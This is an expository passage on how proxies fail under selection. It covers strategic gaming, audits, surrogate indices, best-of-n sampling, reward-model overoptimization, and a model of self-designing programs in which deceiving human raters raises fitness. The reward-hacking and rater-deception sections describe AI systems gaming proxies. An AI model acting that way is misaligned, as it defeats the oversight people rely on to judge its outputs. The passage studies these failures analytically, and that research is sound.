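After the scores are recorded, the candidates can no longer change them, and the decision-maker has a reason to break the commitment. Under the committed rule, a candidate who scores 2 gets an allocation of 1.18, but the best estimate of that candidate's value is 1.48. Switching to the better estimate would cut the error on this batch from 0.289 to 0.258. But if later candidates expect the switch, they will game their scores in response to a weight of 0.742, and the error at that weight is 0.370, worse than at the fixed point.

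A candidate with a known score still has expected value μ(p), but the best rule to announce before candidates respond is flatter than the curve that results from it. This conflict didn't arise in the earlier corrections because the choice of estimate didn't affect the scores.

Competition makes commitment even harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose good borrowers to rivals that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore also interpret the fixed point as a prediction for competitive markets, where only collusion or government intervention could produce a flatter rule. A dominant search engine has more freedom, since websites adapt their pages to its policy in particular.

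### What the model assumes about gaming

Gaming obscures information when participants differ in their ability to game. If every student gained the same ten points from test preparation, the decision-maker could subtract ten from each score, though information would still be lost if many scores reached the maximum. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) similarly assumes that agents, such as insurance plans that report diagnoses, face the same payout model and the same costs of manipulation. The agents differ in their aversion to gaming, and the paper looks for the worst offenders by looking for those with the lowest aversion.

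Frankel and Kartik's model also restricts the decision-maker to linear rules and counts only the accuracy of the allocation. A government that cares about the effort citizens waste on gaming should choose an even lower weight, while an employer who profits from the extra output may prefer a higher one.

The benefit of commitment also depends on the correlation between value and gaming ability. If they are uncorrelated, the committed weight is always at least 79 per cent of the fixed-point weight, however easy the score is to manipulate. Commitment can help far more when the correlation is strongly negative, as it may be if sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products. Frankel and Kartik find an extreme case, with a correlation close to −1, in which the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the scores, while the committed rule is almost perfectly accurate.

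An evaluator with several scores has reason to rely more on those that are harder to manipulate. A lender might give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to how much of the available credit the borrower is using. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) applied a related idea in a large field experiment in Kenya. They modeled the cost of manipulating each kind of behavior and chose decision rules that would remain accurate after people responded to them. These rules outperformed those from standard machine learning methods.

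### When gaming reveals value

Gaming can leave estimates accurate when better candidates find it easier. This is the idea behind signaling, which the economist Michael Spence analyzed in 1973. Suppose that values are positive and each candidate's gaming ability equals their true value, so G = U. The score is then P = (1 + β)U, and dividing by 1 + β recovers U exactly. The fixed point is β = 1/(1 + β), or about 0.618. Every score is 62 per cent too high, but the allocations contain no error, so commitment can't improve them. Candidates still lose about 0.19 per unit of true value by inflating their scores.

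A decision-maker may also value gaming ability itself. For example, a student who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for later courses. Frankel and Kartik consider a target equal to (1 − κ)U + κG, where value U and gaming ability G are uncorrelated. In the worked example, the advice to go below the fixed point reverses once κ exceeds 0.38. A higher weight then helps because it reveals differences in gaming ability, which the decision-maker also values.

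In all these cases the candidates' true values stay fixed. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) studies settings where the response can change the outcome, as when a student raises a test score by learning the subject. A decision-maker may want to predict outcomes after people respond, to encourage improvement, or to learn which features cause the outcome, and the best rule depends on the goal. In the paper's setting, the decision-maker can try a sequence of rules and observe the responses, so each rule serves as an experiment.

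### Mistaken readings that sustain themselves

A curve can also be wrong when nobody games the score, because decision-makers' choices generate the data they learn from. In *Proxy Variables and Feedback Effects in Decision Making*, Clyde (2023) analyzes decision-makers who treat an imperfect proxy as if it were exact. In what he calls a proxy equilibrium, they choose what is best given their beliefs, and their choices produce data that support those beliefs.

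His main example is policing. Suppose that each extra unit of police reduces crime by 2 units, and that the cost of crime varies between towns with a standard deviation of 1. Under Clyde's assumptions about costs, leaders who knew the true effect would add 2 units of police for each extra unit of crime cost. Instead they estimate the effect from national records, in which the changes in police numbers contain errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. If leaders currently add θ units of police per unit of crime cost, the estimated effect is

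2θ²/(θ² + 0.64),

because only part of the recorded variation is real. Leaders then use this estimate as their new θ. If θ is 1.6, the formula gives 1.6 again, so leaders persist in a moderate underestimate. If θ is 0, all the recorded variation is error and police appear to have no effect. Leaders then see no reason to vary police numbers, so the records never contain the evidence that would correct them.

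This second outcome remains an equilibrium however small the errors are, as long as they aren't zero. But leaders are less likely to end up there when records are accurate. In this example, leaders who update repeatedly move toward 1.6 if their initial θ is above 0.4 and toward zero if it is below. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the dividing line would be about 0.005, so almost any real variation would be enough to avoid the second outcome. Clyde also proves that beliefs approach the truth as proxies become more accurate, provided that decision-makers take every available action some of the time. Some deliberate variation in policy therefore protects against the second outcome.

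Clyde's other example concerns firms that learn from earlier entrants to a market. Suppose markets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and entering a market at z earns z − 0.5 on average, so firms should enter only above 0.5. Each market's recorded position can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction. If firms currently enter every market above 0.4, the entrants recorded at 0.4 are really in markets between 0.4 and 0.6, and they break even on average. A firm considering a market at 0.4 therefore expects to break even too, although it will lose 0.1 on average. Entrants in markets between 0.2 and 0.4 would have corrected this estimate, but the records contain none because no firm entered those markets. Under Clyde's assumptions, noisier records always lead to more excessive entry.

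### Signs of gaming in data

One sign of gaming is a rise in scores that an independent measure doesn't confirm. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no rewards attached. Students had to pass the state test to graduate. Teachers gave the test to their own students, and the results affected the teachers' evaluations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color.

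The gap does not directly measure gaming, since the two tests may cover different skills and students may try less hard when nothing is at stake. Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores in Texas rose substantially on NAEP, more than in the country as a whole but less than on the state test.

Frankel and Kartik's reasoning implies that, for comparing students, the average inflation of scores matters less than how much it varies from student to student. The Texas figures are more worrying on this point, because black and Hispanic students gained more than white students on the state test but nearly the same amount on NAEP. Klein and colleagues also cite a survey in which teachers in low-performing schools reported more frequent test preparation. If this preparation inflates scores, the state test will make the gap between strong and weak schools look smaller than it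 is.

Bunching is a second sign. Scores that no one has altered usually form a fairly smooth distribution, so a shortage just below a pass mark and a surplus just above it suggest that someone has moved scores across. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) studied New York's high school exit exams, which schools graded themselves. They estimate that teachers inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cutoffs, until a series of reforms ended the practice. In the published version, they find that inflating a score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points.

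Bunching is easy to see, but it may distort μ only slightly. Suppose that 100 students deserve each mark near a pass mark of 65, and teachers raise 40 of the 64s to 65. The students with a 65 then have an average deserved mark of 64.7. Teachers in New York were also more likely to help high-achieving students near the cutoff, so the inflated marks may have carried some information about ability. A smooth distribution doesn't rule out gaming either. If rewards rise steadily with the score, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, candidates have no reason to bunch at any particular score.

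When estimating μ, the most direct sign that systems are responding to the measurement is a fall in the slope of true value on score after the stakes rise. In the worked example, the slope falls from 1 with no stakes to 0.68 at the fixed point, because the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.47 while the variance of the true values stays the same. Checking the slope requires audited cases from both periods. A falling correlation is weaker evidence, because selection alone can lower the correlation without changing the slope. The slope can also fall for other reasons, such as a noisier test or a population whose true values vary less than before. An analyst can account for a change in the test by comparing the slope with that of a similar group that took the same test with nothing at stake.

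## Estimating the relation from audited cases

An analyst can sometimes determine the true value of a few systems, for instance by having experts study a program for months or by waiting years to see how it turns out. With enough of these audited cases, the analyst can estimate μ(p) directly by plotting true value against score and fitting a curve. This method doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent of the true value.

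The audited systems must come from the population in which the decision-maker will use the curve, with the same rewards attached to the score, since gaming can change the curve. Within that population, the analyst can choose systems by their scores, because μ(p) is an average over systems with the same score, but nothing else related to true value should affect the choice. If auditors skip the systems that are hardest to understand, and these tend to be worse than their scores suggest, the estimated curve will be too high.

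Audits can be inexact as long as their errors average zero at every score, because such errors add scatter around the curve without shifting it. But an auditor who sees the score and adjusts their judgment toward it makes the proxy look more accurate than it is, so auditors should not see the scores.

### Where to spend the audits

Suppose the running example, with a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 10 for both value and error, has 100,000 systems, and the budget covers 400 audits. The 1,000 systems with the top 1 per cent of readings, those above 82.9, have an average true value of 68.8, with a standard deviation of about 7.4. A random sample of 400 would include only about four of these systems, and an average based on four has a standard error of 3.7. Using 100 of the audits on the top 1 per cent reduces the standard error to 0.74 and leaves 300 for the rest of the range. The audits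 must then be weighted to estimate the average for the whole population, because each audit in the top group represents 10 systems and each of the others represents 330.

A straight line fitted to 400 random audits would have a standard error of only about 1.0 at the top group's average reading. This precision comes mostly from assuming that the line stays straight, since few of the audits are near the top. If the true relation bends there, the error can be much larger than the standard error. Averaging within narrow bands of scores requires weaker assumptions, and the analyst can check the line against those averages. The analyst should report the uncertainty separately for each part of the range, along with the highest audited score.

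The analyst should hold out some audited cases from the fitting and test the curve on them. With 25 held-out cases in the top group, the average prediction error has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the test would often miss a bias of 2 points. A harder test is to fit the curve only to the lower scores and predict the true values at the highest scores. This shows how well the curve extrapolates, at least over that distance.

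### Why a high correlation says little about the top

Suppose scores and true values are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The top 1 per cent of scores average 2.67, so the systems with those scores have an average true value of 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40. The table shows how the overall correlation changes if the relation changes only within that top 1 per cent.

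| Relation within the top 1 per cent | Overall correlation | Average true value of the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| No relation, and average value | 0.86 | 0 |
| Same slope with the sign reversed | 0.77 | −2.40 |

In the second row, selecting the top 1 per cent achieves nothing, yet the correlation is 0.86. In a population with the same correlation but a straight-line relation throughout, the top 1 per cent would be worth about 2.3. The correlation can't distinguish the two cases because it depends mostly on the other 99 per cent of systems, which the decision-maker will reject.

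### The surrogate index

When the true value is a long-term outcome, past cases can serve as audits. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to estimate a treatment's long-term effect before the outcome is observed. The index is the expected long-term outcome given a person's characteristics before treatment and a set of short-term measures, called surrogates. It is a version of μ with several proxies instead of one.

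The method needs two samples. The observational sample contains surrogates and long-term outcomes, which the analyst uses to estimate the index. The experimental sample contains treatments and surrogates, but no long-term outcomes yet. The analyst computes the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index of treated people minus that of untreated people. For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1, and a regression on past students predicts an extra $300 of later earnings per mathematics point and $200 per reading point. The estimated effect on earnings is 2 × $300 + 1 × $200 = $800.

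Besides a properly randomized experiment, or one in which the analyst can adjust for how people came to be treated, the method relies on two conditions:

- Surrogacy: among people in the experiment with the same surrogates and prior characteristics, the outcome is independent of the treatment.
- Comparability: people with the same surrogates and prior characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both samples, and the observational sample covers every combination that occurs in the experiment.

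Surrogacy fails if smaller classes also improve social skills that raise earnings but don't show up in test scores. Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. For example, clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases in past data, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would partly distinguish these people from interested customers.

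Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 controls, GAIN raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). Athey and colleagues tried to predict this effect without Riverside's long-term outcomes, using 13,725 people from three other places as the observational sample. The table compares their index with the naive method of assuming the early effect will last.

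| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index comes within 0.3 points of the benchmark, while the naive estimate is nearly twice the benchmark. The test is somewhat easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. They contribute 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 points, so the index had to predict only the other 4.4. Someone studying a new program also wouldn't know in advance that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies.

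Because they had the full data, they could also test the two conditions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no significant violation of surrogacy. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had long-term employment rates about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same history (t = −3.0). A uniform gap like this cancels when comparing treated with untreated people, so the estimated effect can still be accurate, but it would bias the index's estimate of a single system's value.

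Without these conditions, the data constrain the effect much less. It could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points if surrogacy may fail to any degree, or from −7.6 to 19.4 points if comparability may fail instead. Both ranges include zero, so the short-term data can't establish that the program helped unless the analyst has other grounds for believing both conditions hold.

### The surrogate paradox

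A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates positively with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. The drug was approved because it reduced arrhythmias, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug was associated with a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

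*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting this danger. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated because they share a cause? Might the people whose surrogate changes with treatment be different from the people whose outcome depends on the surrogate?

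The last possibility is that the treatment raises the surrogate most where the surrogate affects the outcome least. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, have the same distribution of surrogate scores before treatment. The treatment raises the surrogate by 3 points in group A and lowers it by 1 in group B, an average gain of 1. Each additional surrogate point raises the outcome by 0 in group A and by 2 in group B, an average of 1. The outcome therefore stays the same in group A and falls by 2 in group B, an average loss of 1, even though the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome and the surrogate and outcome have no common cause.

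*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, due to Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogates must go with better outcomes among both treated and untreated people. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of surrogates upward, which means that the share of people above any level must not fall. At each level of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. The reasoning takes two steps:

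1. Giving untreated people the treated group's distribution of surrogates, while keeping the untreated relation between surrogate and outcome, can't lower the average outcome. The surrogates are higher, and higher surrogates go with better outcomes.
2. Switching to the treated group's relation can't lower the average either, because treated people do at least as well at every level.

In the example, treated people with very high surrogate scores come mostly from group A, where the surrogate adds nothing, so they do worse than untreated people with the same scores. Detecting this requires outcomes for treated people, which can come from earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a method for checking across such trials whether effects on a surrogate index predict effects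 on the real outcome. Each trial is then one audited case, so there are usually few cases.

### Best-of-n sampling

Researchers can observe selection on a much larger scale in experiments on language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its score as a proxy for how good people would find an answer. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In a post on the mathematics of this method, OpenAI reports that picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, its web-browsing model.

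Measuring the average true value for each n might seem to require a new batch of answers every time, but one batch is enough. Suppose the batch has N answers, ranked from 1 for the lowest proxy score to N for the highest. The estimator averages over every possible subset of n answers. The answer with rank i wins if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it, so its weight is

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

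where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the weighted sum of the true values. The table works through an invented batch of four answers.

| Proxy rank | True value | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
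| Estimated true value | | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |

True value rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, because the answer with the highest proxy score is poor. At n = 4 the estimate depends on a single answer, so researchers average over many prompts.

Audits are most useful on the answers that carry the most weight. For n = 100, the ten answers with the highest proxy scores in a batch of 1,000 carry about 65 per cent of the weight.

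### The 2022 experiments on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this estimator in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how true reward changes as selection on the proxy gets stronger. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then used the proxies to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

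They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from the original distribution. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves for the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to score higher: d(α − β log d)

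The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Larger proxy models had smaller β, so their gold scores fell less under strong selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The formula held, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in gold reward, so they suspect it happens mainly because the process selects answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

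All these results compare one model's scores with another's. If an answer exploits a flaw that the gold model shares with the proxy, both scores rise even though people find the answer worse. Gao and colleagues describe the main limitation of their work as the lack of a gap between labels and human intent in their setup. The curves therefore show E[gold score | selection], which equals expected true value only if the gold model's errors average zero among the selected answers.

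### What later studies measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The judge was again a model, GPT-4. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data were not enough to tell which formula was right.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and tested it on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n. This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. If the proportion were exact,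 increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by about 40 per cent.

Their explanation assumes that answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about others, so the gain can't exceed the expected gain from picking the best of 2M draws. That is at most about σ√(2 log 2M), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. Limiting the divergence to K separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). They conclude that K should grow in proportion to log M, since a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks selecting for the proxy's errors.

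For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward. Replacing the square root of log M with log M itself explained 99.0 per cent, and fit slightly better than the original formula when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were not normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

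In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on a hand-built proxy that rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length, and tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. The proxy score rose during training, while accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent. Accuracy fell mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 per cent to 10.9 per cent. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which cut off the answer line at the end.

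The size of this loss depends on how true value is defined. If a correct answer is worth 1 and anything else 0, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.07. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a measure that scores a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0. On that scale, the average calculated from the same figures fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04, because the original model's many wrong answers had nearly canceled its correct ones.

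### Beyond the audited scores

Stronger selection produces systems that were rare or absent when the audits took place. Sahoo and Shenk's original model wrote responses averaging 107 words, so audits of its output would have included few that reached the limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data.

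In the running example, the best of 1,000 systems has an average reading of 95.8, and the best of a million averages 118.8. Suppose an analyst has audited many systems with readings up to 95.8 and found that value rises with the reading in a straight line. The audits would fit equally well whether the line continues or levels off at a reading of 95.8, but the best of a million is worth about 84.4 in the first case and about 72.9 in the second.

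Audits can support claims about the average true value at well-covered scores, and about the average above a threshold if they also cover the highest accepted scores. They can also show which of two selection rules did better within the audited range. Predicting whether the average true value keeps rising at scores beyond that range, or where it will peak if it has only risen so far, requires an assumption about the tail beyond what the audits show. For example, the theorems on extreme scores assume that errors are light-tailed and independent.

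Choosing a formula because it fits well also means assuming a shape for the tail. If the two formulas from Gao and colleagues both peak at a gain of 1.25 when d = 2.5, they differ by at most about 0.11 between d = 1.5 and d = 3.5. At d = 5, one gives a gain of zero and the other a gain of 0.77. Their successful forecast supports the best-of-n formula up to n = 60,000 in their setting, but they advise caution about extrapolating further, because more capable models might actively manipulate the proxy.

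Without a tail assumption, an analyst can still bound the average true value of the accepted systems if true value has known limits. Suppose it must lie between 0 and 100, and 10 per cent of the accepted systems have scores above the audited range. Those systems can contribute anything from 0 to 10 points to the average, so the average is uncertain by 10 points even if the audits are perfect for the other systems. If true value has no limits, the average could be anything. Auditing a sample of the high-scoring systems before relying on the selection would replace the bounds with an ordinary standard error.

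## Fitness as the proxy under repeated selection

Repeated selection is harder to audit than a single choice, because each round changes the population that enters the next. Fitness is the natural proxy for studying repeated selection, since it is the rate at which a system produces descendants.

### One generation

Suppose the programs in a population differ in fitness f and utility U, and each program's descendants have the same utility as the program itself. A program with twice the average fitness then doubles its share of the population in one generation. Average utility becomes E[fU]/E[f], with both averages taken over the current population, so the change is

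E[fU]/E[f] − E[U] = Cov(f, U)/E[f].

This covariance term is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The equation's second term, E[f·ΔU]/E[f], accounts for differences between descendants and their parents, where ΔU is the average utility of a program's immediate descendants minus the program's own. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that when ΔU is always zero, the selection term is the whole change. The selection term describes only a correlation. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a trait could cause high fitness, high fitness could cause the trait, or a third factor could cause both.

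The selection term depends on utility only through the conditional mean curve μ(f) = E[U | f]. Averaging first within each level of fitness gives E[fU] = E[f·μ(f)] and E[U] = E[μ(f)]. Therefore

Cov(f, U)/E[f] = Cov(f, μ(f))/E[f].

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that covariance, though usually a measure of straight-line association, gives the exact effect of selection on an average even when the underlying processes are nonlinear.

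Suppose humans rate programs and allot computing resources according to the ratings. A program's rating is its fitness, and it equals the program's real capability plus its skill at deceiving the raters. Its utility is capability minus half of deception. Capability can be 0, 1 or 2, deception can be any whole number from 0 to 8, and all 27 pairs are equally common.

| Fitness | Pairs (capability, deception) | μ |
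|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | 0.5 |
| 5 | (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3) | −1 |
| 8 | (0, 8), (1, 7), (2, 6) | −2.5 |
| 10 | (2, 8) | −2 |

The curve rises to 0.5 at a fitness of 2, falls to −2.5 at 8, and rises slightly to −2 at 10. The variance of capability is 0.67 and that of deception is 6.67, so Cov(f, U) is 0.67 − 0.5 × 6.67 = −2.67. Mean fitness is 5, so one generation of selection lowers average utility by 2.67/5 = 0.53, from −1 to −1.53. Capability improves from 1 to 1.13, but deception increases more, from 4 to 5.33, because it varies more.

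This figure can't be extrapolated. If average utility fell by 0.53 in each of 20 generations, it would reach −11.7, but no program in the population is worth less than −4. The covariance changes as selection alters the population, and *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* notes that knowing the covariance at one moment is not enough to calculate a trait's average beyond the immediate response. Longer forecasts need a model of how the population evolves.

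### Programs that design their successors

In biological evolution, mutations are random and approximately reversible, so a lineage can return to a design it had before. Harris's model of self-designing programs (April 2026 version) instead uses a directed tree that starts from a single program. Each program has one parent, and a lineage never returns to an earlier point on the tree. Even an exact copy counts as a new program with the same fitness.

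The model has two ingredients. The first is the probability Q(m, n) that program n designs program m as its successor. These probabilities depend on the programs, and humans do not control them. The second is the fitness f(n), which humans do control. If y(n) is the amount of program n in one generation, the amount of program m in the next generation is the sum over all n of

Q(m, n) × f(n) × y(n).

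Dividing by the total gives each program's share. Harris leaves out communication between programs, merged code, and designs that respond to the state of the population.

Mean fitness can fall in this model, even though humans reward the fittest programs in every generation. With f in place of U, the selection term of the Price equation is Var(f)/E[f], which is never negative. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is based on this term. But the second term depends on what the programs design, and it can be negative. Suppose half of the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. Selection alone would raise mean fitness from 2 to 2.5. If every program designs successors whose fitness is 1 lower than its own, mean fitness falls to 1.5.

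### Lineage exponents

A program's present fitness is weak evidence of how well its descendants will do. Suppose one program has a fitness of 5 but designs only successors with a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 2 and keeps designing successors like itself. After one generation, the first has 5 descendants and the second has 2. In the third generation, the first has 5 and the second has 8, and the second lineage soon makes up almost the whole population.

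Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which the total amount of a program's descendants grows per generation. If Z(s) is that total after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It equals the long-run geometric mean of the average fitness within the lineage, so a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2. The limit doesn't always exist. If average fitness switches between 1 and 2 in periods that lengthen fast enough, the running geometric mean doesn't converge. In such cases Harris uses upper and lower limits.

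If a population of programs is split into two groups and one group's total grows by a larger factor each generation, that group eventually makes up almost all of the population. With factors of 2 and 1.9, the ratio of the faster-growing group to the other increases about 169-fold in 100 generations.

A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because everything that descends from the descendant also descends from the ancestor. Harris illustrates the consequence with a tree in which every program designs two successors with equal probability, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The starting program has a fitness of 1, and the first step up or down is 1/2, the next is 1/4, and so on. The line that always steps up approaches a fitness of 2 without reaching it. The first-generation program with a fitness of 1.5 therefore has an exponent of 2, while its sibling with a fitness of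 0.5 has an exponent of 1, because none of its descendants can reach a fitness above 1. Any step down permanently lowers a branch's exponent, and the branch's share of the population eventually shrinks toward zero.

### Preserved and locked copies

Fitness can fall unless the designs meet some condition. Harris first considers η-preservation, under which every program has at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Programs could meet this condition by proposing themselves as successors. The running geometric mean of fitness then stays at or above η·f* in the long run, where f* is the highest fitness that programs can reach or approach. This guarantee is weak, since with η = 0.1 and f* = 10 the floor is only 1. Harris also gives an example in which mean fitness alternates forever between a higher and a lower level.

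The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. Developers might approximate this by keeping an unchanged copy of every version in use, with the same claim on resources.

Harris's main theorem is that, under η-locking and with f* finite and positive, mean fitness converges to f*. Fitness also concentrates there, so the share of programs more than any fixed distance below f* goes to zero. To see why, consider the locked programs with fitness above 9.5 when η = 0.1 and f* = 10.

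1. Each program in this group multiplies by more than 9.5 per generation, and all of its descendants stay in the group.
2. A program with a fitness of 9.5 or less adds at most 9.5 descendants to the rest of the population.
3. An unlocked program with a fitness above 9.5 has at most 10 descendants. At least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the group, so it adds at most 9 to the rest.

The rest of the population therefore multiplies by at most 9.5 per generation. Once the locked group exists, it contains programs that multiply faster, so its share of the population goes to 1. The same argument works for every threshold between 9 and 10, so mean fitness rises toward 10.

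The theorem sets no limit on how long a locked program takes to appear or to spread. A locked program of fitness 10 that starts with 1 per cent of the population, against rivals of fitness 9.5, takes about 90 generations to reach half.

### From fitness to utility

Harris then uses the convergence of fitness to derive a result about utility. He treats the population's value as a share-weighted sum, so its expected value is the average of μ(f) over the population. His Theorem 7.1 states that if η-locking holds, f* is finite, and μ is continuous on the interval from 0 to f*, then expected utility converges to μ(f*).

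The proof splits the population into programs near f* and programs far from it.

1. Choose any small margin ε. Because μ is continuous at f*, there is a distance δ such that μ(f) is within ε of μ(f*) for every fitness within δ of f*.
2. Because μ is continuous on a closed interval, it is bounded. For some number M, μ(f) always lies between −M and M, so it can never differ from μ(f*) by more than 2M.
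3. The gap between expected utility and μ(f*) is therefore at most ε plus 2M times the share of programs further than δ from f*.
4. That share goes to zero as fitness concentrates, so the gap eventually falls below any number larger than ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the gap goes to zero.

Continuity matters because a population can approach f* without reaching it. If μ were 5 at every fitness below f* and 0 at f*, a population that approached f* without reaching it would keep an expected utility of 5, even though μ(f*) = 0.

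The theorem places no lower limit on μ(f*) itself. In the example with 27 pairs, μ is highest at a fitness of 2, but evolution carries the population past that point to a fitness of 10, where μ is −2. Locking doesn't correct this, because it preserves the most successful deceivers as reliably as the most capable programs.

### When convergence fails

Harris gives two cases in which fitness behaves well, or seems to, but expected utility does not converge to μ(f*). In the first, a single badly misaligned program is enough to cause a catastrophe. To express this in a sum, he sets U = log f, so a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity. This μ is not bounded near zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. If every generation includes some zero-fitness programs, even one in a billion, expected utility is always minus infinity, although nearly all programs have a fitness close to f*.

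With a finite loss, the theorem applies again, but convergence can be slow. If a zero-fitness program has a value of −1,000,000, such programs lower the average by more than 1 until their share falls to one in a million.

The second case is unbounded fitness. Suppose each program in a main line sends 10 per cent of its descendants to locked copies, 1 per cent to the next program in the line, and 89 per cent to programs with zero fitness. If fitness along the main line grows fast enough, each new program's descendants vastly outnumber everything that existed before. With these percentages, the ratio of each program's fitness to the previous one's must be far above 100 and keep growing. Mean fitness then goes to infinity while about 89 per cent of the population has zero fitness. If μ(0) is very low, expected utility stays low. Harris proves that under η-locking with unbounded fitness, mean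 fitness repeatedly reaches arbitrarily high values, but leaves open whether it can also keep returning to low ones.

Fitness can be unbounded even when the budget of computing power is fixed. Multiplying every program's fitness by the same number leaves their shares of the budget unchanged, so only the ratios between fitnesses matter. For example, fitness is unbounded when humans divide a fixed budget in proportion to a score that has no upper limit.

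### Selection for deception

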